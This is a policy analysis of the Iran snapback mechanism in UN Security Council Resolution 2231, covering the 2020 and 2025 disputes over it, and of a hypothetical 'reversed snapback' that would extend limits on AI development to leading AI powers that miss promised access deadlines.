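# Snapback clauses and their use to restrict leading AI powers that miss promised access deadlines

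## What a snapback clause is, and what turning it on AI leaders would mean

A snapback clause is a provision in an international agreement that automatically restores lifted restrictions after one party reports a breach, unless a designated body votes to keep them lifted. The best-known example is in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse a nuclear deal with Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) used the clause in August 2025, and governments still disagree about its effect.

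The Iranian snapback clause applied to the weaker party. Iran had made promises, and several great powers could punish it for breaking them. A reversed snapback would apply to the stronger parties. States without leading AI companies would agree to limit what they build, and states with such companies would promise them access to the technology by a fixed date. If the leaders didn't provide access by then, the limits would apply to them too. This is a hypothetical treaty design, not existing law, so unlike the Iranian clause it has no track record.

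### The bargain with Iran

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions that sanctioned Iran and restricted its nuclear programme. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, had reported Iran for breaking its safeguards agreement. In 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Iran accepted inspections and limits, including a 3.67 per cent ceiling on uranium enrichment, in return for sanctions relief. Some of the relief came early, and the rest followed a schedule. The UN arms embargo stayed for five years and the missile restrictions for eight, and the Council was due to end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October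 2025.

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, explains that the powers granting sanctions relief worried about an Iranian violation after the sanctions had gone, when any one of the Council's five permanent members could veto new ones. They wanted to be able to withdraw the relief without a new agreement, so they arranged for the Council to vote on keeping the sanctions off. If that vote failed, the sanctions would come back. Grajewski (2025), in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, describes this as a reversal of the burden and notes that the word "snapback" never appears in the resolution.

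In May 2018 the United States left the deal while Iran was complying with it, as Davenport told Just Security, and the American sanctions that followed ended nearly all the economic engagement the deal had permitted. Tehran later argued that the E3 were themselves in breach because the promised economic benefits had never arrived. That complaint may be self-serving, since Iran had been violating the deal's limits from 2019 onwards, but one can still see a gap in the design. The snapback could restore restrictions only on Iran, and the deal had no automatic penalty for a power that failed to deliver relief.

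### The AI bargain

The AI bargain would follow the same order, with restraint first and reward later. Some states, called the claimant states, would forgo advanced AI or accept limits on it. The incumbents, meaning the leading AI developers and the states that host them, would continue developing it. In exchange, the incumbents would make an access promise, which is a commitment to give the claimant states the use of specified AI models, computing power or know-how by a set date.

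This exact exchange is hypothetical, but parts of it resemble published proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a pact in which the United States and China would lead a group of states that caps the size of AI training runs, while today's safe applications stay available. Those limits would apply to the leaders from the first day, so a reversed snapback would have no further limits to impose on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but it requires governments to collaborate on establishing measures, which they could do for years without delivering anything.

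The simplest reason incumbents might deliver late is that the other side has to meet its obligations first. In a hypothetical agreement, the claimant states accept limits at signing and the incumbents owe them access after two years. If the incumbents deliver a year late, the claimant states have held back for three years instead of two, and the incumbents have had another year to lengthen their lead. What the incumbents promised at signing has also aged. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website's commentary on a draft AI treaty, puts the lifecycle of AI chips at typically only a few years. On that figure, a one-year delay could remove a good part of the promised hardware's value.

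Political leaders also talk about leading in AI as a goal in itself. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that US President Donald Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" in September 2026, using his preferred term for AI, and added that there would probably be no second place. Two months later his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that holds these views will struggle to justify handing over know-how on schedule.

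Computing power raises a further difficulty because incumbents want it at home. In November 2026 Trump said at a press briefing that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The remark may never become a rule, but if it does, an American promise to build computing capacity inside a claimant state would conflict with it.

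Incumbents would sometimes have honest reasons for delay. The treaty commentary on If Anyone Builds It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Other states would find it hard to tell whether an incumbent that held something back for this reason was sincere or making an excuse, and the claimant state would lack its promised access either way.

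An incumbent has more reason to delay access the more that access would help the recipient compete. AI companies make their living by selling the use of their models, so they have little to gain from withholding a subscription to a finished model. They have a strong reason to delay sharing training methods or chip factories. A reversed snapback would therefore matter most for the promises that incumbents would be least willing to make.

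### The four parts of an automatic clause

Any automatic clause has a trigger, a clock, a default and a restriction. The trigger is the act, usually a notification, that starts the clock, which is the time allowed for a decision or a settlement. The default is what happens if the deciding body adopts nothing in that time, and the restriction is the set of limits the default imposes on a named party.

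| Part | Resolution 2231 (fact) | Reversed snapback (construction) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A JCPOA participant notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" | A claimant state notifies an agreed body that promised access is late |
| Clock | 30 days | A period that the parties fix in advance |
| Default | UN sanctions return | Limits extend to the incumbents |
| Restriction | The Council's earlier measures against Iran | Limits that the parties have drafted for the incumbents |

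When a body cannot agree, it ordinarily leaves things as they are, which helps the accused. A snapback clause gets most of its force from changing that default, so that restrictions return unless the body agrees otherwise and deadlock helps the accuser. The Iranian clause went further by using a reverse veto, in which a veto blocks continued relief and so brings restrictions back. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto because, as Grajewski points out, Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution that would have continued the relief.

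Copying that design into an AI agreement would not produce the same result. The United States and China both host leading AI developers and hold vetoes in the Security Council. If the Council had to vote on keeping incumbents free of limits, a veto by either country would only bring the limits on. But they could vote in favour, gather nine votes, and stay free unless another permanent member vetoed the resolution. The 2015 design suited the states most likely to accuse Iran because three of them already had vetoes. Most claimant states have none, so they would need a different body or voting rule for a deadlock to give them the same power.

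### Restoring, extending and releasing

The default can restore old restrictions, extend existing restrictions to a party that has never been under them, or release the disappointed side from its own duties.

Restoration is the easiest to draft. When negotiators wrote Resolution 2231, the Council had already adopted the measures against Iran, and governments had applied them for years. Everyone knew roughly what their return would involve, so the clause only had to refer back to them.

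A reversed snapback would extend to the incumbents limits that had previously applied only to the claimant states. But limits written for a country that has agreed not to build advanced AI do not easily fit a company that has already built it. It would be unclear whether a cap on training covered models the company finished years ago or a training run that is half done, and whether the company would have to stop selling its models or only stop improving them. If the text said only that "the same limits" applied to the incumbents, the parties would have to fight over these questions after the deadline, when the incumbents would be the stronger side. The parties would therefore have to write and agree on the restrictions at the outset, while the incumbents still wanted something from the bargain.

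The need for consent makes this harder still. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 without Iran's consent, and the snapback could later restore those sanctions. The Council could not do the same to the United States or China, since either could veto the attempt. In practice, a reversed snapback could impose restrictions on the incumbents only if they had agreed to them in advance.

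A release clause is much easier for claimant states to use than one that extends limits to the incumbents. It frees the promised party from its own duties when help does not arrive and puts no restriction on the promisor. A claimant state would need no vote or foreign cooperation to use it; it would stop observing its limits. But release reduces the amount of AI development under restraint, whereas extension increases it. Anyone who supported the bargain because advanced AI seemed dangerous would lose the restraint they had bargained for.

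How much the threat of release would worry an incumbent depends on what the claimant state could do once released. Whatever the legal merits of Iran's conduct, the violations that began in 2019 brought it technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons, as Davenport told Just Security, and that frightened the other parties. A state that had spent several years not training large models might have few of the chips or engineers it needed to catch up. Its departure would embarrass the incumbents diplomatically but perhaps do little else. The weakness of this threat is the main argument for trying extension, even though it is hard to draft.

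### How things stood in late 2026

The two AI agreements announced in the autumn of 2026 fall far short of such a bargain, because their reported commitments include no promise to give other states access to AI by any date. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. A few days earlier, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had set up a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

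The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, KJZZ reports. Bessent described an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Bessent's remarks shortly before the meeting left open whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

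The Straits Times reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China is the other main incumbent and not a claimant state, so this is not an example of a broken access promise, but it shows how quickly a government that controls the supply can tighten it by administrative decision.

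A binding access deadline may still exist somewhere, perhaps in a bilateral deal on chips or data centres that attracted little notice. The general pattern suggests that such deadlines are unlikely to be common. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the field early in 2025 and found that many initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. It proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable.

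A reversed snapback would address a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* identifies. The paper lists the continued enforcement of initial benefit-sharing promises among the hurdles that agreements on advanced AI would face, even if states had entered them in good faith. A web search found no published proposal to use a snapback clause in an AI agreement, though a single search is weak evidence that none exists.

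## How the snapback in Resolution 2231 works, step by step

The procedure comes from two texts. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA cover a complaint by one participant against another and its route to the UN Security Council. Paragraphs 10 to 15 of the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* cover what happens there. The resolution reprints the JCPOA as an annex, but the two texts don't carry the same legal weight. Every UN member has to carry out the decisions the Council takes in paragraphs 11 and 12, because it takes them under Article 41 of the UN Charter, its power to impose sanctions. The Council only "endorses" the JCPOA and urges states to implement it.

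### From complaint to notification

A participant with a complaint would first take it to the Joint Commission, the body through which the participants supervised the deal. The commission met every quarter and whenever a participant asked. The annex reproduced in *Joint Commission*, a document from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists reviewing alleged non-performance "with a view to resolving" it among the commission's tasks. Iran could also bring complaints about the other participants to the commission, but its remedy at the end of the process was very different.

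The commission had 15 days to resolve the issue. After that, any participant could refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either side could also ask for a three-member advisory board, with one member chosen by each side and a third who was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission could then consider for up to five days.

The stage lasts 35 days, although those periods add up to 50. Under paragraph 36, the advisory board works "in parallel with (or in lieu of)" the ministers, so its 15 days either overlap with theirs or replace them. The same paragraph refers to everything up to the end of the board's work as "this 30-day process", and the last five days bring the total to 35. *Iran* (2025), a briefing by the organisation Security Council Report, also gives 35 days.

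The normal length was 35 days, but the participants could extend the commission's and the ministers' periods by consensus, so the accused state couldn't obtain an extension against the complainant's wishes. The participants agreed to an extension the only time anyone used the procedure against Iran. Sievers and Daws (2020), who wrote a handbook on the Council's procedure and update it online, record in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* that the E3 referred Iran to the commission on 14 January 2020, and that the participants extended the time limit later that month without setting a new one.

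If a complainant was still dissatisfied at the end of the dispute process and believed the issue amounted to significant non-performance, it could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. Paragraph 36 doesn't define "significant", and no court or inspector had to agree with the complainant. Even an advisory board opinion in favour of the accused wouldn't have stopped the complainant from acting.

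### Thirty days in the Security Council

A notification to the Security Council triggers snapback. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, the notification should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps, but paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only that a "JCPOA participant State" notify the Council of an issue that the state "believes" constitutes significant non-performance. The word "State" appears to exclude the European Union, which paragraph 10 counts among the participants. In September 2025, Britain's representative relied on paragraph 11 to argue that the process required only such a notification, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia objected that the E3 had not exhausted the earlier steps.

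Within ten days of the notification, any member of the Council may submit a draft resolution to "continue in effect the terminations", which would keep the old sanctions lifted. If nobody does, the president of the Council, a role that rotates monthly among members, must submit one. The Council must vote within 30 days of the same notification.

Under the text, a Council president friendly to the accused state couldn't prevent snapback by refusing to submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" such a resolution, and it can't adopt a draft it never receives. The president's duty to submit one helps the accused state more than its accusers, because it guarantees a vote on keeping the relief. Even so, the E3 wanted the process to finish before Russia took over the presidency in October 2025, according to Security Council Report.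 They may have feared procedural trouble more than the text warranted.

Under paragraph 13, the sanctions relief continues if the notifying state informs the Council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved. The accused state can't stop the snapback by declaring that it is back in compliance. In 2025 the three European governments each notified "individually", so Iran would probably have had to satisfy all three.

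Under paragraph 12, the sanctions return "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", so the Council could also prevent their return by adopting a different resolution, such as one that postpones the matter. That resolution too would need nine votes and no veto, so a permanent member that wanted the sanctions restored could block it.

If nobody uses these exits, the sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The Council doesn't have to find that Iran broke the deal. Including the 35-day complaint stage, the process takes 65 days from first complaint to restored sanctions if no one agrees to an extension.

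### Nine votes and the reverse veto

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution like this one passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without vetoing the resolution, but its abstention doesn't count towards the nine.

Under paragraph 11, the sanctions stay off only if the Security Council adopts a draft resolution to that effect, which needs nine votes. One permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by voting against the draft. Any seven members can do the same by voting against it or abstaining, because only eight possible yes votes then remain.

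| What happens in the Council | Ordinary draft to impose sanctions | Paragraph 11 draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more vote yes, and no permanent member votes no | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
| Nine or more vote yes, but a permanent member votes no | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Eight or fewer vote yes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Nobody calls a vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

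The voting rule is the same in both columns. The negotiators changed only the question the Council votes on and what happens if no resolution passes. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, call the arrangement a mirror image, and some Council diplomats called it "reversing the power of the veto".

The snapback does not require a veto, though summaries of the clause sometimes suggest it does. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, for example, describes a permanent member introducing a draft to continue the relief and then vetoing it. That would work, but any Council member or the president could introduce the draft, and it could fail by getting fewer than nine votes. Germany, which has no veto, could trigger the clause alone.

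The idea was not entirely new in 2015. Sievers and Daws point to Council sanctions committees that sometimes treated a proposal as adopted unless every member agreed to reject it. Paragraph 16 of Resolution 2231 itself contained a smaller default of this kind, under which the Joint Commission's recommendations on nuclear-related trade with Iran counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them within five working days. This default favoured trade with Iran, and a permanent member could have protected an approval by vetoing the resolution to reject it.

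All fifteen Security Council members voted for Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Russia and China thus accepted in advance that they could not veto the return of the sanctions.

### What comes back

Paragraph 12 restores six resolutions, which "apply in the same manner as they applied" before July 2015. Four of the six contained sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's guide, and the other two came back with them.

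| Resolution | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | Demands that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing; no sanctions |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Bans trade in listed nuclear and missile goods, freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, and creates a sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Freezes the assets of 28 more people and organisations, and calls for restraint in selling Iran major weapons and in new government lending |
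| 1803 (March 2008) | Bans travel by certain listed people, extends the trade restrictions, and calls for cargo inspections and vigilance over Iranian banks |
| 1835 (September 2008) | Reaffirms the earlier resolutions; no new sanctions |
| 1929 (June 2010) | Bans the sale of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy arms to Iran, prohibits Iranian ballistic missile activity, widens the asset freezes, and provides for a panel of experts |

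When the Council lifted the sanctions, it also terminated a seventh resolution, Resolution 2224 of June 2015. Paragraph 12 doesn't list it, so snapback doesn't restore it.

The default also ends the sanctions relief in paragraph 7 of Resolution 2231 and the special procedure in paragraphs 16 to 20 for approving nuclear-related trade. But under exemptions that survive, other participants may still help Iran convert part of its Fordow enrichment plant to make stable isotopes, take surplus enriched uranium out of the country in exchange for natural uranium, and rebuild the Arak reactor to an agreed design. These projects were part of the bargain to limit Iran's nuclear programme, so sanctions against them would have undermined the limits the sanctions were meant to enforce.

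Paragraph 14 gives some protection to companies that did business with Iran while the sanctions were off, because the restored measures don't apply retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned. But the work under the contract must be consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and "the previous resolutions", which are the ones that have just come back. Suppose a company agreed in 2022 to sell Iran tanks, after the UN arms restrictions in Resolution 2231 had lapsed. Resolution 1929 bans the sale of tanks, so on a plain reading paragraph 14 doesn't protect deliveries still due after the snapback.

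The resolution protects past business more firmly. Paragraph 15 rules out retroactive measures against people or companies for dealings that complied with the rules at the time. Paragraph 28 preserves an older exception to the asset freeze that lets a listed person or company make payments due under a contract that predates its listing, subject to conditions. But in paragraph 29 the Council stresses that states should make sure Iran can't bring claims over contracts that the sanctions prevented anyone from carrying out.

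### Why the power to trigger had an end date

The JCPOA's preamble sets out the goal of eventually treating Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A permanent snapback would have kept Iran under threat of the old sanctions even after that.

The participants gave the snapback clause an expiry date. Under paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, all the resolution's provisions, including the power to trigger the snapback, end ten years after Adoption Day, when the deal came into effect. The Council then also closes the Iranian nuclear file. Adoption Day was 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal on 20 July, so the power to trigger the snapback was due to end on 18 October 2025.

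Under paragraph 9, the termination in paragraph 8 doesn't happen if the old sanctions have already returned under paragraph 12. A participant that wanted to keep the sanctions available beyond October 2025 therefore had to restore them before the deadline, and a notification with fewer than 30 days left would probably have come too late. This gave the E3 a reason to act that was unrelated to any new Iranian breach, because they would lose the power for good if they waited.

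By 28 August, the E3 no longer had time to start with a new complaint, because the full 65 days would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the clause expired. They relied instead on the complaint they had made in January 2020.

### The clause in use, August to September 2025

On 28 August, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) sent the Council their foreign ministers' notification in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. Its main evidence was a series of reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Security Council Report's summary, Iran had accumulated more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, some of it enriched to 60 per cent. The letter also described the E3's efforts to settle the dispute since 2020, including seven rounds of meetings with Iran over the previous year, the kind of account paragraph 37 calls for. It lists the resolutions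 due to return but leaves out 1835, perhaps by oversight. The omission seems to make no difference, since paragraph 12 fixes the list and 1835 imposed no sanctions.

Russia and China circulated a draft the same day, but it would have extended the JCPOA's ten-year term and Resolution 2231 by six months. No member submitted the kind of draft described in paragraph 11 within the ten days, so South Korea, which held the presidency that month, introduced one on 8 September. Under its single operative paragraph, the earlier sanctions would "remain terminated".

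South Korea didn't schedule a vote immediately because Iran was still talking to the E3 and the IAEA. The IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume inspections, but the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and no one could have checked its implementation before the 30 days ran out. A call between the foreign ministers on 17 September also failed, and South Korea then scheduled the vote.

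The Council voted on 19 September, the twenty-second day. Four members supported the draft (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it (Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and two abstained (Guyana and South Korea). The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

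France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each have vetoed the draft, and Security Council Report expected an American veto if the draft reached nine votes. It received only four, so it would have failed even if all three had abstained. The outcome was fairly clear the day before, when Security Council Report counted at least eight members that were unlikely to support the draft, one more than needed to defeat it. Sievers and Daws had pointed out in 2020 that the elected members could matter in this way, although most commentators were watching the permanent ones.

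The reversed question was still decisive. If the same nine members had instead voted for a new resolution to impose sanctions, they would have had exactly the number of votes they needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The 2025 vote is therefore good evidence that the default works, but weaker evidence about the reverse veto, which nobody had to use. A reversed snapback for AI is still hypothetical, but the vote suggests that a body without vetoes could produce a similar effect if it required a large majority to keep the leading AI powers free of limits.

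A week later, on 26 September, Russia and China put their six-month extension to a vote. This was the closest anyone came to invoking the clause "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The extension failed by 4 votes to 9 with 2 abstentions, and every member voted as before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France's representative told the Council that his country would oppose the text unless Iran agreed to substantive negotiations.

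The thirtieth day after the notification was 27 September. Sources give two dates for the return of sanctions because midnight GMT at the end of that day was still 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, where the Council sits. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) uses GMT and gives 28 September, while a US statement on the website Iran Watch uses Washington time and gives the evening of 27 September. The German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) gives "20:00 EDT (00:00 GMT) on 27 September", but that date is correct only for the EDT time.

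Iran and Russia accept neither date, because they consider the notification invalid and deny that the sanctions returned at all.

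## The disputes over who could trigger it in 2020 and 2025

Once a state has validly notified the Security Council, its opponents can do little to stop the sanctions returning, so a government that wants to keep them off does better to argue that the notification is invalid. The E3 argued this against the United States in 2020, and Iran, Russia and China argued it against the E3 in 2025.

### The American attempt of August 2020

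The United States wanted to keep the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end on 18 October 2020. On 14 August, it asked the Security Council to extend the embargo indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting yes, while China and Russia voted no and the other eleven members abstained (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati 2020, *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*). Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. By Washington's count, that would bring back all the old sanctions, including the arms embargo, on 20 September.

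Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 lets only a "JCPOA participant State" trigger snapback, and the United States had left the JCPOA in May 2018. Craft (2020), the US ambassador to the UN, argued in *Letter dated 21 August 2020* that the United States still held that power.

Craft's argument starts from paragraph 10, which lists China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran and labels them the "JCPOA participants". She read the label as a fixed definition. Paragraph 11 repeats the term but adds the word "State", which excludes the European Union. In her reading, the drafters had therefore considered who should be able to trigger snapback and had narrowed the list once. They could have narrowed it further, to states "currently" participating or fully performing their commitments, but they didn't. She added that if the list had no bearing on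 paragraph 11, the drafters would have had no reason to define the term in paragraph 10.

Craft also argued that leaving the nuclear deal did not affect the US right to trigger snapback. Only the Council can amend a resolution, she said, so one state's conduct can't change a term the Council has defined. As an example, she cited a 2020 resolution that defines "the Malian parties" as Mali's government and two alliances of armed groups, and argued that no country could declare that one of the three was no longer a Malian party.

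Craft treated the JCPOA, which the Council had only endorsed, as a political arrangement without legal force, so in her view the American withdrawal broke no legal duty. Critics said that a state in breach of its obligations can't use the rights that go with them. Craft replied that the United States had not breached any.

The other participants answered that the United States had forfeited the right by leaving. On the day of the notification, the E3 wrote that it was not "effective". Craft was arguing against a reading in which paragraph 10 only supplies a shorthand and "participant State" in paragraph 11 has its own meaning.

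The wording supports Craft more than the outcome suggests, since paragraph 10 names the United States and paragraph 11 contains nothing about leaving. But her comparison with Mali is weak, because an armed group in Mali remains a Malian party whatever anyone declares, while a state that stops participating is no longer a participant in the ordinary sense of the word. She argues from what the drafters could have written, but they could also have named certain states in paragraph 11 if they had wanted to give them the trigger permanently. Her reading would also let a state abandon every commitment in the deal and keep the power to end Iran's sanctions relief, and it is hard to see why Iran would have agreed to that.

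No judge or official settled the question. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused in writing to recognise the American claim. The United States lobbied Indonesia and Niger, which held the presidency in August and September, to introduce the draft that paragraph 11 calls for, intending to veto it, but neither did. Davenport told Just Security that the Council president held that the United States couldn't use the mechanism because it was no longer a participant. On 31 August the United States vetoed an Indonesian draft on counter-terrorism, and other members took the veto partly as a reprimand.

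The president has a duty to submit a draft only after a valid notification, so by not submitting one, the two presidents treated the notification as invalid, which was the point in dispute. The United States held that the thirty days had begun, and nearly everyone else disagreed.

Gowan and colleagues point out that nobody in the UN system had the authority to settle the dispute. The International Court of Justice might have given an opinion if the Council had asked, but that could have taken months. Secretary-General António Guterres stayed out of it and said that Council members "need to interpret their own resolution". His inaction suited the majority, who could treat it as proof that the American claim had no force. The United States itself later spoke as if the old sanctions had not returned in 2020. In September 2025, according to the United Nations, the American representative told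 the Council that they would return after the 27th of that month.

### The E3's case and their offer to wait

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, so the simple form of the 2020 objection did not apply to them. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 (2025) warned that they were prepared to trigger the snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted their offer of an extension.

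The notification that Beutin and colleagues delivered on 28 August lists breaches that differ greatly in seriousness. In early 2020 Iran had exceeded its 130-tonne heavy water limit by less than three tonnes, though inspectors had since lost track of the stock. It had resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the JCPOA forbade it, and stopped the inspections that the deal required. By May 2025 it had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than nine times the quantity at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The ministers added that this material had no credible civilian use.

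The claim that the total stockpile was more than 40 times the limit depends on how the limit is measured. In their August letter, the E3 compared about 8,400 kilograms with a limit of 300, a multiple of 28. The higher multiple fits the limit of 202.8 kilograms that Gowan and colleagues cite, which counts only the weight of the uranium, not of the whole compound that contains it.

Iran's representative told the Council that his country had not breached the deal. The government's fuller position was that its steps since 2019 were lawful, reversible responses to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to make up for it. The argument was therefore much more about who was entitled to complain than about how much uranium Iran had.

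According to Security Council Report, the E3 offered to support a limited extension of Resolution 2231 if Iran restored the IAEA's access to its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and resumed negotiations with the United States. Davenport told Just Security that the extension would have lasted six months. The power to restore sanctions would have remained in place during that time.

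The offer looked like a poor exchange for Iran. Accepting it meant making concessions and remaining under the threat of snapback for longer, when that threat would end on 18 October and the Council would close its file if Iran did nothing. The Iranian Foreign Ministry called the offer an attempt to use the snapback as leverage and insisted that the resolution expire on schedule. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that talks in Geneva on 25 August ended without agreement. The next day Iran announced that inspectors had gained access to Bushehr, its working nuclear power plant, but it was unclear whether they would ever see the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The E3 sent their notification two days later.

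### The Cairo agreement and the six-month draft

Iran made a further concession after the thirty-day period began. On 9 September, in Cairo, it signed an agreement with the IAEA on how to resume inspections. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, presented it as a way to reconcile Iran's legal duty to accept inspectors with a new Iranian law restricting cooperation with them. The text stayed secret. According to Security Council Report, Iran was reportedly to submit an account of its highly enriched uranium before the two sides negotiated a new inspection mechanism, apparently subject to approval by Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

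The agreement thus partly addressed two of the E3's conditions, access and the stockpile. It set no deadlines and did not address talks with the United States. France's representative later told the Council that Iran had offered "intermediate options" in place of those talks and had still not disclosed where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. He called that disclosure a minimal demand.

Russia had meanwhile proposed its own extension. Its first draft, from 24 August, would have prolonged the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 and barred the Council from any substantive discussion of either during that time. Several members objected that this would prevent the E3 from using the snapback at all. Russia and China deleted this restriction and, in late September, added a passage welcoming the Cairo agreement.

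The Council rejected the draft on 26 September by 9 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions. Opponents mostly complained that it required nothing of Iran. According to the United Nations, Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with dates. Russia's representative replied that the text already contained almost everything the Western members had called for.

Iran treated the two extensions differently. Its Foreign Ministry had said that the resolution must expire on schedule and that any other course would set a bad precedent. Yet on 26 September Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi praised the Russian and Chinese draft, which would have delayed the expiry by six months, as a "genuine endeavour" to keep diplomacy open. Iran would evidently accept a later date if it came without conditions.

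### The charge of bad faith

Iran, Russia and China offered three reasons why the E3 could not use the snapback. One was that the E3 had never made an honest attempt to settle the dispute. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out all three and assesses them under international law.

This argument needs a rule that requires good faith. Paragraph 37 of the JCPOA partly provides one by calling for an account of good-faith efforts. In their account, the E3 listed negotiations in 2021 and 2022 and two compromise packages that Iran rejected in March and August 2022. Iran blames the failure of the earlier talks on American refusal to compromise and on Europeans who raised unrelated issues.

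The argument also requires proof that the E3 acted dishonestly, for which Iran relied on the events of September 2025. Araghchi told the Council that the Cairo agreement had answered the concerns about inspections. He also said that he had reached an understanding with the French foreign minister two days before the meeting of 26 September, and that American pressure had caused it to fail. France's representative described Iranian refusals during the same week. There is no public record of those talks, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

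The Cairo agreement came twelve days after the E3 sent the notification, so it can't show that they were insincere at the time. At most it shows that they should have stopped the process afterwards. But paragraph 13 left that decision to them, and they had named their conditions in advance.

Iran has a better case if it attacks the conditions themselves. The E3 were asking it to resume talks with a government that had bombed its nuclear sites two months earlier. Davenport told Just Security that it was unclear whether Iran saw the United States as a credible negotiating partner. She also thought full compliance within thirty days was unrealistic because the strikes had made verification so difficult, though she noted that the E3 seemed ready to accept less. But difficult demands can still be made in good faith, and neither the JCPOA nor the resolution has a provision voiding a notification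 made in bad faith.

### The unfinished dispute procedure

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) responded to the E3's notification the same day, saying that it contravened the JCPOA's dispute procedure. Iran, China and Russia treat the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 as a single instrument because the deal is annexed to the resolution. They argue that a state may therefore notify the Council under paragraph 11 of the resolution only after completing the steps in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, which the E3 had not done. *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (Iranian Foreign Ministry, 2025) concludes that the E3's letter was not a notification at all.

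Britain disputed the starting point and relied on paragraph 11 alone, which contains no such condition. Craft had supplied much of the legal support for this view in 2020, when she argued that annexing a document to a resolution doesn't make it binding. The E3 had refused to accept Washington's argument that the plain text of the resolution prevails, but in 2025 that argument became useful to them. Their positions were consistent, because their objection in 2020 was that the United States had stopped being a participant.

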